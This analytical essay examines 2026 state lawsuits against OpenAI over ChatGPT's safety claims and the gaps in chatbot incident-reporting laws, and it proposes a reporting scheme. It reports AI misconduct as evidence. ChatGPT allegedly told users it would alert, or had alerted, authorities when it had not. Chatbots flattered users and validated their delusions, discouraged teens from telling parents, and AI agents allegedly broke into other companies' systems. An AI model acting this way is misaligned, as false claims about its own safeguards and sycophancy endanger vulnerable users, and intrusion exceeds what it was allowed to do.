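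Corley allowed only narrow redactions, which the plaintiffs had requested. Conversations with practical guidance on weapons and explosives stay out of the release, and the parties have 14 days to discuss how to file them under seal. The plaintiffs also wanted to redact possible sexual content involving a minor, but Corley refused because she considered ChatGPT's response to someone who "identified herself as a minor struggling with mental health issues" a central issue.

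The chats from before the ban should show how specific Van Rootselaar was, including whether she mentioned a place, a person or a date. Conversations from the second account can show what ChatGPT told her later, but not what the reviewers knew in June. The plaintiffs will need OpenAI's internal messages to find out whether the investigators recommended calling the police and who turned them down.

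## State lawsuits over ChatGPT's safety claims

In 2026 state governments began suing OpenAI, alleging that it had presented ChatGPT as safe while it had reason to know otherwise. Florida sued first, on 1 June, and named both the company and Sam Altman as defendants. Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits in their own courts on 14 October. Texas also sued in October, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*, and California followed in November (Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026)).

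States had already used this kind of claim against Meta. In January 2026, Kentucky used it against a chatbot company, Character Technologies, and Bloomberg Law's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* called the complaint a template for other states.

### What Florida has to prove

News From The States reports that Florida's *Complaint* opens with a screenshot of OpenAI's parental controls page, which carries the words "Built with safety in mind". The first numbered paragraph says only "Not so."

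Florida's test for deception is close to the federal one, so the state doesn't have to show that anyone at OpenAI knew its statements were misleading. Knowledge does affect the penalty, which is up to $10,000 for each wilful violation, meaning one where the company "knew or should have known" that its conduct was deceptive. If a court found 75,000 violations, as the jury did in New Mexico's case against Meta, the maximum penalty would be $750 million.

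Florida makes nine other claims, including negligence, design defect, public nuisance and fraud. Fraud is harder to prove because it normally requires that the company knew its statement was false and that people relied on it. Florida alleges that OpenAI "has known, or should have known" that ChatGPT is unsafe for teenagers, but proving only that OpenAI should have known would not be enough for fraud.

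The eight October suits share lawyers and long identical passages, according to Bernard and Hendrix. The suits stress what OpenAI told parents, and they allege that even the app's 12+ and 13+ age ratings contributed to a false impression of safety. Arizona also alleges that ChatGPT encourages teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discourages them from telling their parents, according to AsiaOne's *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026).

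The states also complain about AI agents that broke into other companies' systems. Iowa has a separate count about OpenAI's testing of such agents, and Arkansas wants OpenAI to pause its testing of advanced models (Stan, 2026, *Arkansas sues OpenAI, alleging it misled users about ChatGPT safety*). These claims may matter a great deal, but they have little to do with what OpenAI knew about users in distress.

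### Four statements and the evidence against them

Florida claims personal knowledge only of OpenAI's public statements and alleges everything else "upon information and belief". Its complaint contains no internal telemetry or product test results and relies mostly on journalism, former employees and publicly available research.

| What OpenAI said | What Florida says it knew | Kind of evidence |
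|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT "helps keep teens safe by default" | People who used ChatGPT longer were lonelier and more dependent on it | A published study that OpenAI helped to run |
| Safety is "core to our mission" | A safety team got 1 to 2 per cent of the company's computing power after a promise of 20 per cent | A *New Yorker* article based on interviews with insiders |
| Its safety framework required extensive testing of high-risk systems | OpenAI evaluated GPT-4o in one week | Current and former employees, quoted in the press |
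| GPT-5 is like a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket" | Its models could give advice on committing crimes | OpenAI's own technical report on GPT-4, from 2023 |

The study in the first row is the four-week trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. Florida credits it to MIT alone, which is a tactical mistake, because OpenAI's part in the research is the best proof that the company knew the result. The study is weaker evidence that ChatGPT is unsafe for teenagers, since its participants were adults and it found only a correlation.

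The safety team in the second row studied how to control future AI systems more capable than people, so its budget has little bearing on whether a 15-year-old can safely talk to ChatGPT about a break-up. OpenAI also promised the team less than Florida suggests. Its 2023 announcement offered a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then, spread over four years.

The rushed evaluation of GPT-4o is more damaging, since one employee said that staff planned the launch party before they knew whether the model was safe. But the team that complained of being "squeezed" evaluates catastrophic risks. With three more months, it would probably have studied dangers such as help with weapons, and might still have missed users' emotional reliance on the model.

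Florida can quote a few internal documents that others had already made public. After Altman allegedly said the legal department considered a safety review unnecessary for a new model, OpenAI's general counsel wrote in one of them that he was "confused where sam got that impression". In another, Ilya Sutskever, then the chief scientist, accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". These documents may persuade a jury that Altman is careless with the truth, but they concern what he told colleagues, and Florida has to prove that OpenAI misled the public.

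The states could use their own letters to prove some of what OpenAI knew. In August 2025, 44 attorneys general wrote to OpenAI and 11 other recipients about chatbots that had sexual conversations with children (Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Demands Companies End Predatory AI Interactions with Kids* (2025)). In December, a second letter described harm to vulnerable users and demanded better safeguards (Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Continues Fight to Protect Children* (2025)). The letters don't prove that their accusations are true, but they make it hard for OpenAI to say later that nobody had raised the subject.

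### OpenAI's published figures

Florida does not use OpenAI's October 2025 estimates of how many users show signs of suicidal intent or emotional attachment. The estimates would help prove that the company knew it had many vulnerable users when it later advertised ChatGPT as safe for teenagers, but not that ChatGPT had harmed those users. OpenAI could also point out that it did not hide the estimates, since it published them itself.

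The test results that OpenAI published on the same day might be more useful to the states. The company had only just created its tests for emotional reliance and delusions, so any earlier claim that ChatGPT handled such conversations safely would have been made without them. Federal consumer law requires an advertiser to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) applied this rule to DoNotPay, which sold a chatbot as "the world's first robot lawyer". The FTC alleged that DoNotPay had never tested whether the chatbot performed as well as a human lawyer, and the company agreed to pay $193,000. A company therefore can't excuse a specific safety claim by saying that it never looked for the problem. The states would still need to find such a claim in OpenAI's advertisements.

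In its defence, OpenAI repeated to reporters its 15-minute daily average for teenagers and said that nearly nine in ten of those who use ChatGPT do so for learning, information or other productive purposes. Laura Zimmerman of Common Sense Media told AsiaOne in reply that a chatbot can do a pupil's homework in seconds, and questioned whether OpenAI knows which users are teenagers. A low average is also compatible with heavy use by some teenagers. If one in fifty used ChatGPT for three hours a day and the rest for 11 minutes, the average would be just over 14 minutes.

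### What ChatGPT said about its own safeguards

Florida also argues that ChatGPT deceives people by saying "I" and by imitating emotion. For adults, this is one of its weaker arguments, because nearly all of them know they are using a computer program. The argument is stronger for children, because the FTC judges a practice aimed at a particular group by how that group would understand it.

The complaint mentions a stronger example, the case of Joshua Enneking, only in a list of violent incidents. Enneking died by suicide in 2025. According to his family's lawsuit, ChatGPT had told him that it would alert the authorities if he described specific, imminent plans, and it did not. ChatGPT also falsely told Allan Brooks that it had reported their conversation. Someone who believes help is coming may stop looking for it elsewhere. Both statements describe a specific safeguard, and OpenAI can check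 whether it existed.

OpenAI could answer that a chatbot's mistake is not a statement by the company. A Canadian tribunal rejected a similar argument from Air Canada in 2024, after the chatbot on the airline's website gave a passenger wrong information about fares. That ruling does not bind American courts, and the case differs because Air Canada's chatbot was there to tell customers about the airline's own services. But OpenAI still had good reason to make sure that ChatGPT described itself correctly.

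### OpenAI's response and likely defences

OpenAI responded to the October suits by saying that "no system can be perfect" and listing its safeguards, including parental controls and break reminders. It also asked for policies that cover the whole industry, "not just one company", according to Platformer's report *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026).

OpenAI will probably argue first that most of the quoted statements are general praise, which lawyers call puffery. Courts do not treat vague boasts as factual claims, because reasonable people don't rely on them. "Core to our mission" is almost certainly puffery, and "Ph.D. level experts in your pocket" probably is too. "Helps keep teens safe by default" is more specific, because it refers to settings that someone can test, but "helps" is a weak claim. OpenAI can probably show that the default settings reduce some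 risks. If parents understand the statement to mean that their children are safe unless somebody changes the settings, it is much harder to defend, partly because parents get no alerts until they and their child link their accounts.

The dates are also a problem for Florida. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, so its page about them can't be older than that. Adam Raine's death and the Florida State University shooting both happened earlier, in April 2025. They can help show what OpenAI later knew, but the state also needs evidence that ChatGPT was still unsafe when the company made the statements. The October suits have a similar weakness, since the events they allege may all have happened before OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens in August 2026. The states reply that the new version is not clearly less dangerous. Their best support is the Youth AI Safety Institute's test,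 in which parents received only two alerts.

OpenAI can also say that it **disclosed the risks**. It published the GPT-4 report in 2023, admitted in August 2025 that safeguards can weaken in long conversations, and displays a notice under the chat box that ChatGPT can make mistakes. Florida objects that the advertisements leave this out. The notice is a decent answer to complaints about wrong tax advice, but it does not warn parents that a teenager might become dependent on the chatbot. The other two disclosures do little to inform parents, because few of them read technical reports or company blogs before letting a child use an app.

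Lack of reliance is a good defence to the fraud claim. Florida asserts that consumers relied on OpenAI's statements, but it does not name any parent who chose ChatGPT because of the LinkedIn post containing the phrase "safe by default". The deception claim does not require reliance, only that the statement was likely to mislead.

**Federal law** is a less promising defence to a claim about OpenAI's own advertising, which Section 230 does not cover. Florida says it is bringing no federal claims, which should help it stay in state court. But one of its counts uses the federal children's privacy law as a standard for what is unfair, and Congress barred states from imposing inconsistent rules on that subject. In a case against Google, the Ninth Circuit held that a state claim matching the federal rule is not inconsistent with it, though Florida's courts don't have to follow that decision.

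A more basic difficulty with this count is that the federal law requires general services such as ChatGPT to have actual knowledge of child users before it applies to them. Florida infers that knowledge from widespread news reports about children who use chatbots. OpenAI could learn from such reports that it has young users, but not which accounts are theirs, and a court may require knowledge of specific accounts.

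### Getting internal data without a lawsuit

State investigators can often demand a company's records before they decide whether to sue. A state that sues first has to write its complaint from public sources and wait for the court to order the company to produce its records. In August 2026, the Alabama Attorney General's *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026) ordered OpenAI to respond in an investigation of possible deceptive practices. Such a subpoena compels a company to hand over documents, although the company can ask a court to narrow it. OpenAI has said it is cooperating with the attorneys general who demanded records in June, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026).

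The FTC has an even broader power. Section 6(b) of the Federal Trade Commission Act lets it order companies to answer detailed questions for a study, even if it does not suspect them of breaking the law. In September 2025 it sent such orders to seven companies that offer companion-style chatbots: Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. They had to explain, among other things:

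- how they test and monitor for harm, before and after releasing a chatbot
- how they reduce that harm, especially for children
- what they tell users and parents about the risks and the intended audience
- how they enforce their own rules, such as age limits
- how they make money from users' engagement
- how they use or share personal information from conversations

The first question would have covered the last slide in the growth team's presentation at Nora's company. It is just as useful when a company has no such slide, because the company must then state in writing that it does not look for harm. A prosecutor could later compare that answer with the company's advertising about safety. Together, the answers about money and monitoring can show whether a company measured daily use in every product test but never measured distress.

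The states had nothing to quote from the FTC's study by June 2026, when Florida filed a complaint that did not mention the companies' answers. The FTC generally has to keep confidential business information secret, although it can share it with state law enforcers who promise to do the same. Its studies are also slow. It sent similar orders to nine social media and video companies in December 2020 and published its staff report in September 2024. On that timetable, a report on chatbots would appear in the middle of 2029, long after most of the versions it described had been retired.

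A state subpoena is probably the quicker way to test a claim such as "safe by default". The attorney general could ask who approved the wording, what evidence they had seen, and whether anyone had objected. If the staff who wrote the claim had never seen the company's tests with teenagers, that would be a serious finding even if the tests had gone well.

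## Reporting duties for chatbot companies

A reporting duty requires a company to disclose information without waiting for an official to request it through a subpoena or an FTC order. Drug makers, for example, must report serious adverse events when they learn of them. Legislators passed many chatbot laws in 2025 and 2026, but very few require a company to tell a public authority that a particular user has been harmed.

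An invented case shows the gap. Daniel is a 38-year-old surveyor who uses a general-purpose chatbot like ChatGPT. In January he asks it to tidy up his reports. By May he talks to it most of the night and believes it is conscious and has chosen him to announce a new theory of gravity. The chatbot encourages him. He loses his job, and in June he spends three weeks in hospital with delusions. He never mentions suicide or hurting anyone. His wife sends the company the discharge letter and 40 pages of chats, and a support worker reads them, so the company has actual knowledge of what happened to him.

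### California's yearly count of referrals

Suppose Daniel lives in California. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), in force since January 2026, covers anyone who offers a "companion chatbot" to users in the state, which it defines as an AI system that gives human-like answers, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. The law excludes bots used only for customer service or business tasks, and some video-game characters and voice assistants.

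Companies may dispute whether the definition covers general-purpose chatbots. An analysis of the bill for the California Legislature contrasted ChatGPT and Gemini with apps marketed as companions, such as Replika. But the definition depends on what a chatbot can do, not how it is marketed, and *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) concludes that it probably covers some general-purpose chatbots. That seems the better reading, partly because legislators reused the definition in a 2026 law named after Adam Raine, who used ChatGPT.

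An operator must have a protocol to prevent its chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm, and it must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. From July 2027, it must also report every year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention. The report must contain only the number of crisis referral notices from the previous calendar year and a description of the operator's protocols. The office publishes the data.

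Daniel never mentioned suicide, so he adds nothing to the count. Even for suicidal users, the count is not very informative. If two companies each have 10,000 suicidal users in a year, one might detect 9,000 of them and refer each three times, for a total of 27,000 notices, while the other detects 2,000 and refers each once. The more careful company would report more than 13 times as many notices, and a reader could easily conclude that its chatbot is more dangerous. OpenAI says ChatGPT gave Adam Raine more than 100 referrals. Those could have raised such a total, but a reader would not have learned from it that they all went to one boy, or that he died.

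An earlier version of the bill would have required better figures. Companies would have reported how often they detected suicidal thoughts and how often the chatbot itself brought up suicide, according to another analysis for the California Legislature. Outside auditors would also have checked their compliance. The figure on how often chatbots raised suicide would have been especially useful because it describes the product as well as its users.

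A company that skips the report also risks little under SB 243 itself. The law lets only people injured by a violation sue, for their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, and it is hard to think of anyone a missing report would injure. California's attorney general could probably sue under the state's general unfair competition law instead.

### Adam's Law and children

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, on 10 September 2026, with OpenAI's support. Under the enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), a company that determines there is a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm by a child must, from July 2027, notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's, give the child a direct way to reach a crisis line, or do both. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’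 social media*, reported that companies will have to alert parents if a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm, but the enacted text is narrower and lets a company comply by adding only a crisis-line button.

The duty is stricter after the harm has happened. If a company knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed "based on" conversations with its chatbot, it must notify a parent where practicable and keep the relevant conversations for at least three years. "Based on" could mean either that the conversations led to the harm or that the company learned of the harm from them. Under the first reading, a company that disputes causation, as OpenAI does in the Raine case, could argue that the duty never arose.

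The company doesn't have to tell the state about the death, but the attorney general receives summaries of independent audits. The first audits of existing chatbots are due by January 2029, and later ones every two years. The attorney general can obtain a full audit report for cause but must keep it confidential, and the public gets a high-level summary. Legislators dropped two provisions of an earlier version, described in an analysis for the California Legislature, that would have given researchers access to anonymised audit data and required the attorney general to publish a yearly report.

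If Daniel were 16, the law might have helped him earlier, because it limits children to two hours a day and turns off the chatbot's memory of past conversations unless a parent changes the settings. But his hospital stay still would not require the company to notify his parents or preserve his chats, because those duties concern suicide and self-harm.

The law's complaint channels may be more useful. A company that admits children must let outsiders report child-safety incidents to it directly. By January 2028, the attorney general must also open a public channel for consumers' complaints about companion chatbots. The wording of that section is not limited to children, so Daniel's wife could probably use the channel, but the company would still have no duty to pass on the email she had already sent.

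### New York and the other states

New York's law took effect before California's. AGORA's *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* (2025) gives the full text. The law defines an "AI companion" as a system that remembers earlier sessions, asks unprompted questions about emotions and sustains a dialogue about personal matters. It excludes systems "primarily designed and marketed" for efficiency, research or technical assistance, and the maker of a general-purpose chatbot would probably rely on that exclusion.

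The New York State Senate's *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025) requires chatbot operators to make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts and self-harm and to refer the user to crisis services. Operators must also remind users every three hours that they are not talking to a human. They don't have to report anything to anyone. In October 2026 the state added restrictions on chatbots' behaviour with children, according to ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026), but these do not protect adults.

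Twelve states had passed companion-chatbot laws by September 2026, and nine of the laws take effect in 2027. *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) found that all 12 require a protocol for suicidal users. Several also require one for other dangers, such as severe emotional crises or eating disorders, and under those laws Daniel's chatbot might have had to direct him to help. Colorado, Georgia and Oregon require companies to escalate cases where a user shows repeated or severe signs of crisis. Such a rule would have been relevant to Adam Raine's 377 alleged flags.

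Tobey and colleagues identify four themes in these laws: disclosure that the user is talking to AI, protection of minors, crisis protocols, and limits on chatbots that pose as professionals. Reporting individual injuries to a government is not one of them. More laws may follow, since the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counted nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 states.

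### The European Union's rules on serious incidents

If Daniel lived in Lyon, the EU's AI Act might require the company to report his illness. Serious incidents under the Act include those in which an AI system directly or indirectly causes someone's death or serious harm to their health. Two of the Act's articles deal with such incidents.

Article 73 covers high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. It generally gives a company 15 days to report a serious incident to the national authorities, or 10 days if someone has died. A general-purpose chatbot is not normally a high-risk system, so this article would probably not apply to Daniel's chatbot.

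Article 55 covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which roughly means the most capable ones. Their providers must track serious incidents and report relevant information to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". This duty has applied since August 2025. The Act doesn't set a deadline in days, but a voluntary code of practice does. A company that follows the code sends a first report within 10 days of learning that its model was involved in a death, and within 15 days for serious harm to health. The code explicitly includes mental health. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and xAI signed the chapter that contains these rules. Meta refused to sign, but Article 55 still applies to any model it offers in Europe that poses systemic risk.

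The deadline applies only if the company establishes or reasonably suspects that its model contributed. The American drug rule is stricter, because it applies whatever the company thinks of the cause. Daniel's company could argue that he would have become ill anyway, or that a rule about systemic risk is not meant for one man's illness. But his wife's email includes chats in which the model encouraged his delusion. A reasonable person would at least suspect that the model contributed to his illness, so the company should probably report it.

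| Law | What triggers a duty | What a public authority receives | Maximum penalty | A report about Daniel? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 | A user expresses suicidal thoughts or self-harm | A yearly count of referrals, from July 2027 | $1,000 per violation or actual damages, in private suits | No |
| Adam's Law | A credible, imminent threat of suicide or self-harm by a child, or a known death or serious self-harm | Summaries of audits, but no reports of individual cases | $15,000 per affected child for each intentional violation | No |
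| New York | A user expresses suicidal thoughts or self-harm | Nothing | $15,000 a day | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | A serious incident involving a model with systemic risk | A first report, within 10 or 15 days under the code | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Probably |

### Other laws that leave Daniel out

Another California law, SB 53, has required AI companies to report some incidents since January 2026. Developers of the most powerful models must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, and must alert an authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. These incidents are events such as the theft of model weights, loss of control over a model, or a catastrophe that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. An individual's breakdown does not qualify.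 If a chatbot contributed to 60 separate suicides in a year, they would probably count as 60 separate events, each too small to require a report.

Medical software rules don't cover general-purpose chatbots either, because their makers do not market them as medical products, as *Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2025) points out. Two of these researchers work in British mental health clinics and have seen similar patterns in patients with emerging psychosis and mania. In the United States, a company that sold a therapy chatbot as a medical device would generally have 30 days to tell the FDA that the device may have contributed to a serious injury. A company that makes no medical claims has no such duty, even if far more of its users are in distress.

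### Dangerous products and very large platforms

Section 15(b) of the US Consumer Product Safety Act is an example of a faster reporting rule. A firm that makes or sells an ordinary consumer product, such as a heater or a pram, must inform the Consumer Product Safety Commission within 24 hours of obtaining information that reasonably supports certain conclusions. These include that the product has a defect that could create a substantial hazard, or that it creates an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death. If the information is unclear, the firm can investigate first, normally for no more than ten working days.

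This rule almost certainly does not cover a chatbot, which is hard to describe as an "article" sold to consumers. If it did, Daniel's case alone might not require a report, because one illness rarely proves a defect. Nora's company would have stronger evidence, because its A/B test had linked a new version to extra suicide flags. The company could spend ten working days reading a sample of the conversations, but would then need a good reason not to report.

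A related section of the same Act requires a manufacturer to report when, within a set two-year period, at least three lawsuits over deaths or grievous injuries from one model of a product end in settlements or judgments for the plaintiffs. Nobody has to decide whether the product was defective. A similar rule for chatbots would be easy to apply, but the reports would come years after the harm, and companies would argue about whether two versions of a chatbot are the same model.

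The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines to assess the systemic risks of their services at least once a year if they have more than 45 million monthly users in the EU and the Commission has designated them. These risks include serious harm to users' physical and mental wellbeing. The companies must also reduce the risks they find, pay for an independent audit and publish reports. Fines can reach 6 per cent of worldwide turnover.

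OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly European users of ChatGPT's search feature in 2025, far above the threshold. But a duty that covers ChatGPT as a search engine might not cover Daniel's conversations with it about gravity at three in the morning. If it did, he would appear in the assessment only as part of a percentage.

A chatbot company can have all the kinds of information these laws were written for. The drug rules suit a letter about one patient, section 15(b) suits a worrying product test, and the Digital Services Act suits a prevalence figure. A law that copied only one of them would miss the other two kinds of information. California's yearly count is a poor population figure.

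### A Yellow Card for chatbots

Britain set up its Yellow Card scheme in 1964, after the drug thalidomide caused severe birth defects. Doctors, pharmacists and patients use it to report side effects to the medicines regulator, now the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency. They only have to suspect that a medicine was the cause. The scheme also accepts reports about medical devices, including software.

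Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues (2026), in *An Echo Chamber of One*, propose adapting it to mental health harms from AI. They argue that clinicians see the patients but don't know how the model works, developers have the conversations but lack clinical training, and regulators can enforce rules but have no data to act on. Under their proposal, clinicians would identify cases and report them in a standard form. Researchers and developers would use the reports to find and fix faults, and regulators would check that the faults were fixed.

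Most of the laws above rely on what a company detects in its own conversations, but a company cannot see hospital admissions. The company learned about Daniel only because his wife wrote to it. If she had not, his psychiatrist would have been the only professional who knew about both his illness and his chatbot use, and only if the psychiatrist had asked. Au Yeung and colleagues want psychiatrists to ask new patients about chatbots as routinely as they ask about drugs. They suggest asking which systems a patient used, for how long and how late at night, and whether the patient thought the AI was sentient.

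They also suggest asking what happened when the patient stopped using the chatbot. Drug reports include the same question about a medicine, but for chatbots the answer is weaker evidence of the cause. Daniel stopped using his chatbot when he entered hospital, where he also got medication and sleep, so his recovery would not show which of these changes helped.

Under a voluntary scheme, a company could still ignore what it knew. Drug makers are legally required to report, while British patients and doctors generally report voluntarily. A chatbot scheme would need both a legal duty for companies and voluntary reporting by others. Au Yeung and colleagues also call for companies to be required to notify authorities of incidents.

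### The study of 185 reports

With no official reporting scheme in place, a support group called the Human Line Project collected reports itself. Between August 2025 and February 2026, people used a form on its website to describe harm to their own or someone else's mental health that they linked to a chatbot. The group removed identifying details and passed the responses to King's College London. Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues published the analysis in September 2026 as *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*.

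The researchers received 237 responses and set aside 52 that were empty, duplicated or too short on detail to use. The remaining 185 consisted of 95 accounts that people wrote about themselves and 90 about a relative, partner or other person. Two clinicians read each account and recorded what it described, and a third settled their disagreements.

The researchers found delusional beliefs in 102 of the 185 reports. In 50 of those, the chatbot had reportedly validated the person's beliefs. The most common theme was that the AI was conscious, as Daniel believed. More than half of all the reports described social isolation, a third the breakdown of a relationship, and about one in six a lost job. Four described a death by suicide. In the minority of reports that gave a duration, the person had typically used a chatbot for about a year.

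These figures do not measure how common such harm is. The people who filled in the form had found a support group for chatbot harm, so the 55 per cent rate of delusions among them is surely far higher than the rate among all users. Nobody knows how many people had similar experiences but never heard of the form. ChatGPT features in 126 of the reports, but its share may simply reflect its popularity, since it had about 900 million weekly users.

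The study can't establish cause either. It had no comparison group, the accounts were written from memory, and nobody checked the diagnoses. Some of these people would have developed delusions anyway and then talked to a chatbot about them. Of the 95 who wrote about themselves, 52 reported an earlier psychiatric diagnosis. Only eight of the 90 accounts by others mentioned one, but the form for those accounts had no question about it. The overall figure of 32 per cent for previous mental illness is therefore probably too low.

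That form also asked directly whether the person had said that the AI was conscious, alive or real. The question may have made this belief look more common than it would have in unprompted accounts. An official scheme should test its questions first.

In most of the 86 reports that gave a month, the harm began between April and September 2025. That April, OpenAI released the sycophantic HH version of GPT-4o and let ChatGPT draw on past conversations. Morrin and colleagues note that the pattern may merely reflect growing use of chatbots. The form also opened that August, when recent events were fresh in people's minds. The researchers fairly describe their findings as preliminary signal detection.

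The paper discloses that two of its researchers have received OpenAI funding for unrelated research and that another runs the Human Line Project. These interests could bias the paper in opposite directions.

### Objections to a reporting duty

Many reports would be unreliable. Morrin and colleagues had to discard more than a fifth of their reports. Drug regulators have the same problem, so they treat reports as a reason to investigate further. Chatbot reports are easier to check than drug reports because the company usually has a record of the conversations. It can check whether the chatbot really told Daniel that his theory was correct. Au Yeung and colleagues compare secure logs of this kind to an aircraft's flight recorder, but warn about the privacy risks.

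A more serious difficulty is that experts don't agree on how to define the harm. "AI psychosis" is a popular label, not a diagnosis, and people use it for anything from mania to strong attachment. In the study, paired clinicians agreed on whether a report described delusions 71 per cent of the time. They would have agreed about 40 per cent of the time by chance, which gives a kappa (a measure of agreement beyond chance) of 0.52.

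*Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) offers one way to classify harmful chatbot replies. The researchers generated more than 2,000 scenarios from 18 real cases and used them to simulate conversations with four models. An AI grader judged that 37 per cent of the replies it classified made the user's situation worse, and the researchers sorted those replies into 15 patterns of failure. These patterns could help companies describe what a chatbot did wrong, but they do not define when a person has been harmed. The grader also judged each reply without seeing the earlier conversation.

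A law can avoid most of the difficulty by basing the duty to report on outcomes, as drug law does. The clinicians in the study agreed 89 per cent of the time on whether someone had been admitted to hospital, with a kappa of 0.74, and they agreed every time on deaths by suicide. The law could therefore require a company to report any death, suicide attempt or hospital admission that someone plausibly links to its chatbot, without having to decide whether the person was psychotic. This would leave out emotional reliance and loneliness, which rarely put anyone in hospital and are better tracked through surveys and prevalence figures.

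Privacy is a stronger objection to reporting for chatbots than for medicines. A drug report contains a dose and some dates, but 40 pages of Daniel's chats discuss his marriage, his fears and his theory of gravity. He may have recovered and not want anyone to read them, even though his wife sent them in. The first report doesn't need to include the chats and could instead give his age group, the version he used, his hours of use and the outcome, under a code instead of his name. The company could preserve the chats in case a regulator needed them, and the regulator could ask for Daniel's consent before reading them unless others were in urgent danger.

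Businesses also worry about cost. The California Chamber of Commerce's *SB 1119 (Padilla) Companion Chatbots* (2026) opposed an early version of Adam's Law unless legislators amended it, but called the bill an important step in the right direction. Adam's Law now exempts companies with less than $500 million in yearly revenue from its audits until 2032. This exemption probably covers many makers of companion apps, which people use for a relationship.

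Reporting individual cases should be much cheaper than an audit. Suppose the company hears about one reportable outcome per 100,000 users each year, and each report takes four hours. A firm with 200,000 users would file two reports a year, which would take one working day. A company with 800 million users would file 8,000, which would take about 18 full-time employees. Because the work grows with the number of users, small firms need simple forms more than an exemption.

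A company might also try to avoid the duty by letting software answer all its complaints, so that no employee learns of a hospital admission. The law could prevent this by counting the deadline from when the complaint arrives, whether or not anyone reads it.

### Employees who disclose risks

If a company does not report what it knows, its employees may be the only people who can. SB 53 bars developers of the most powerful models from punishing employees who tell the attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. This protection covers only employees responsible for assessing or managing critical safety risks. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for such warnings.

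These protections would not cover a member of the growth team at Nora's company who wanted to show the attorney general the last slide, because they don't apply to her job or to the kind of danger the slide concerns. For the same reasons, they would not cover the support worker who read about Daniel.

California's general whistleblower law is broader. It protects employees who tell a government agency, or a manager with the power to investigate, about something they reasonably believe breaks the law. An employee could use it to report that a company has no crisis protocol or that its safety advertising is false. But a company that keeps quiet about Daniel breaks none of the California laws described above, so an employee who reported only that silence would have a weak claim to protection. A duty to report such cases would also protect employees, because hiding a case would then be a violation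 they could safely report.

The EU's whistleblower rules have covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, and people can report breaches anonymously through the AI Office's online tool. A support worker in Dublin who saw her employer ignore a serious incident could report the failure and be legally protected from dismissal for doing so.

US senators introduced an AI Whistleblower Protection Act in 2025. It would protect people who report a company's failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger that AI poses to public health or safety, even if the company has broken no other law. A product test that showed a rise in suicide flags might well meet that description. One user's breakdown probably would not, unless the employee could show that others were in the same danger.
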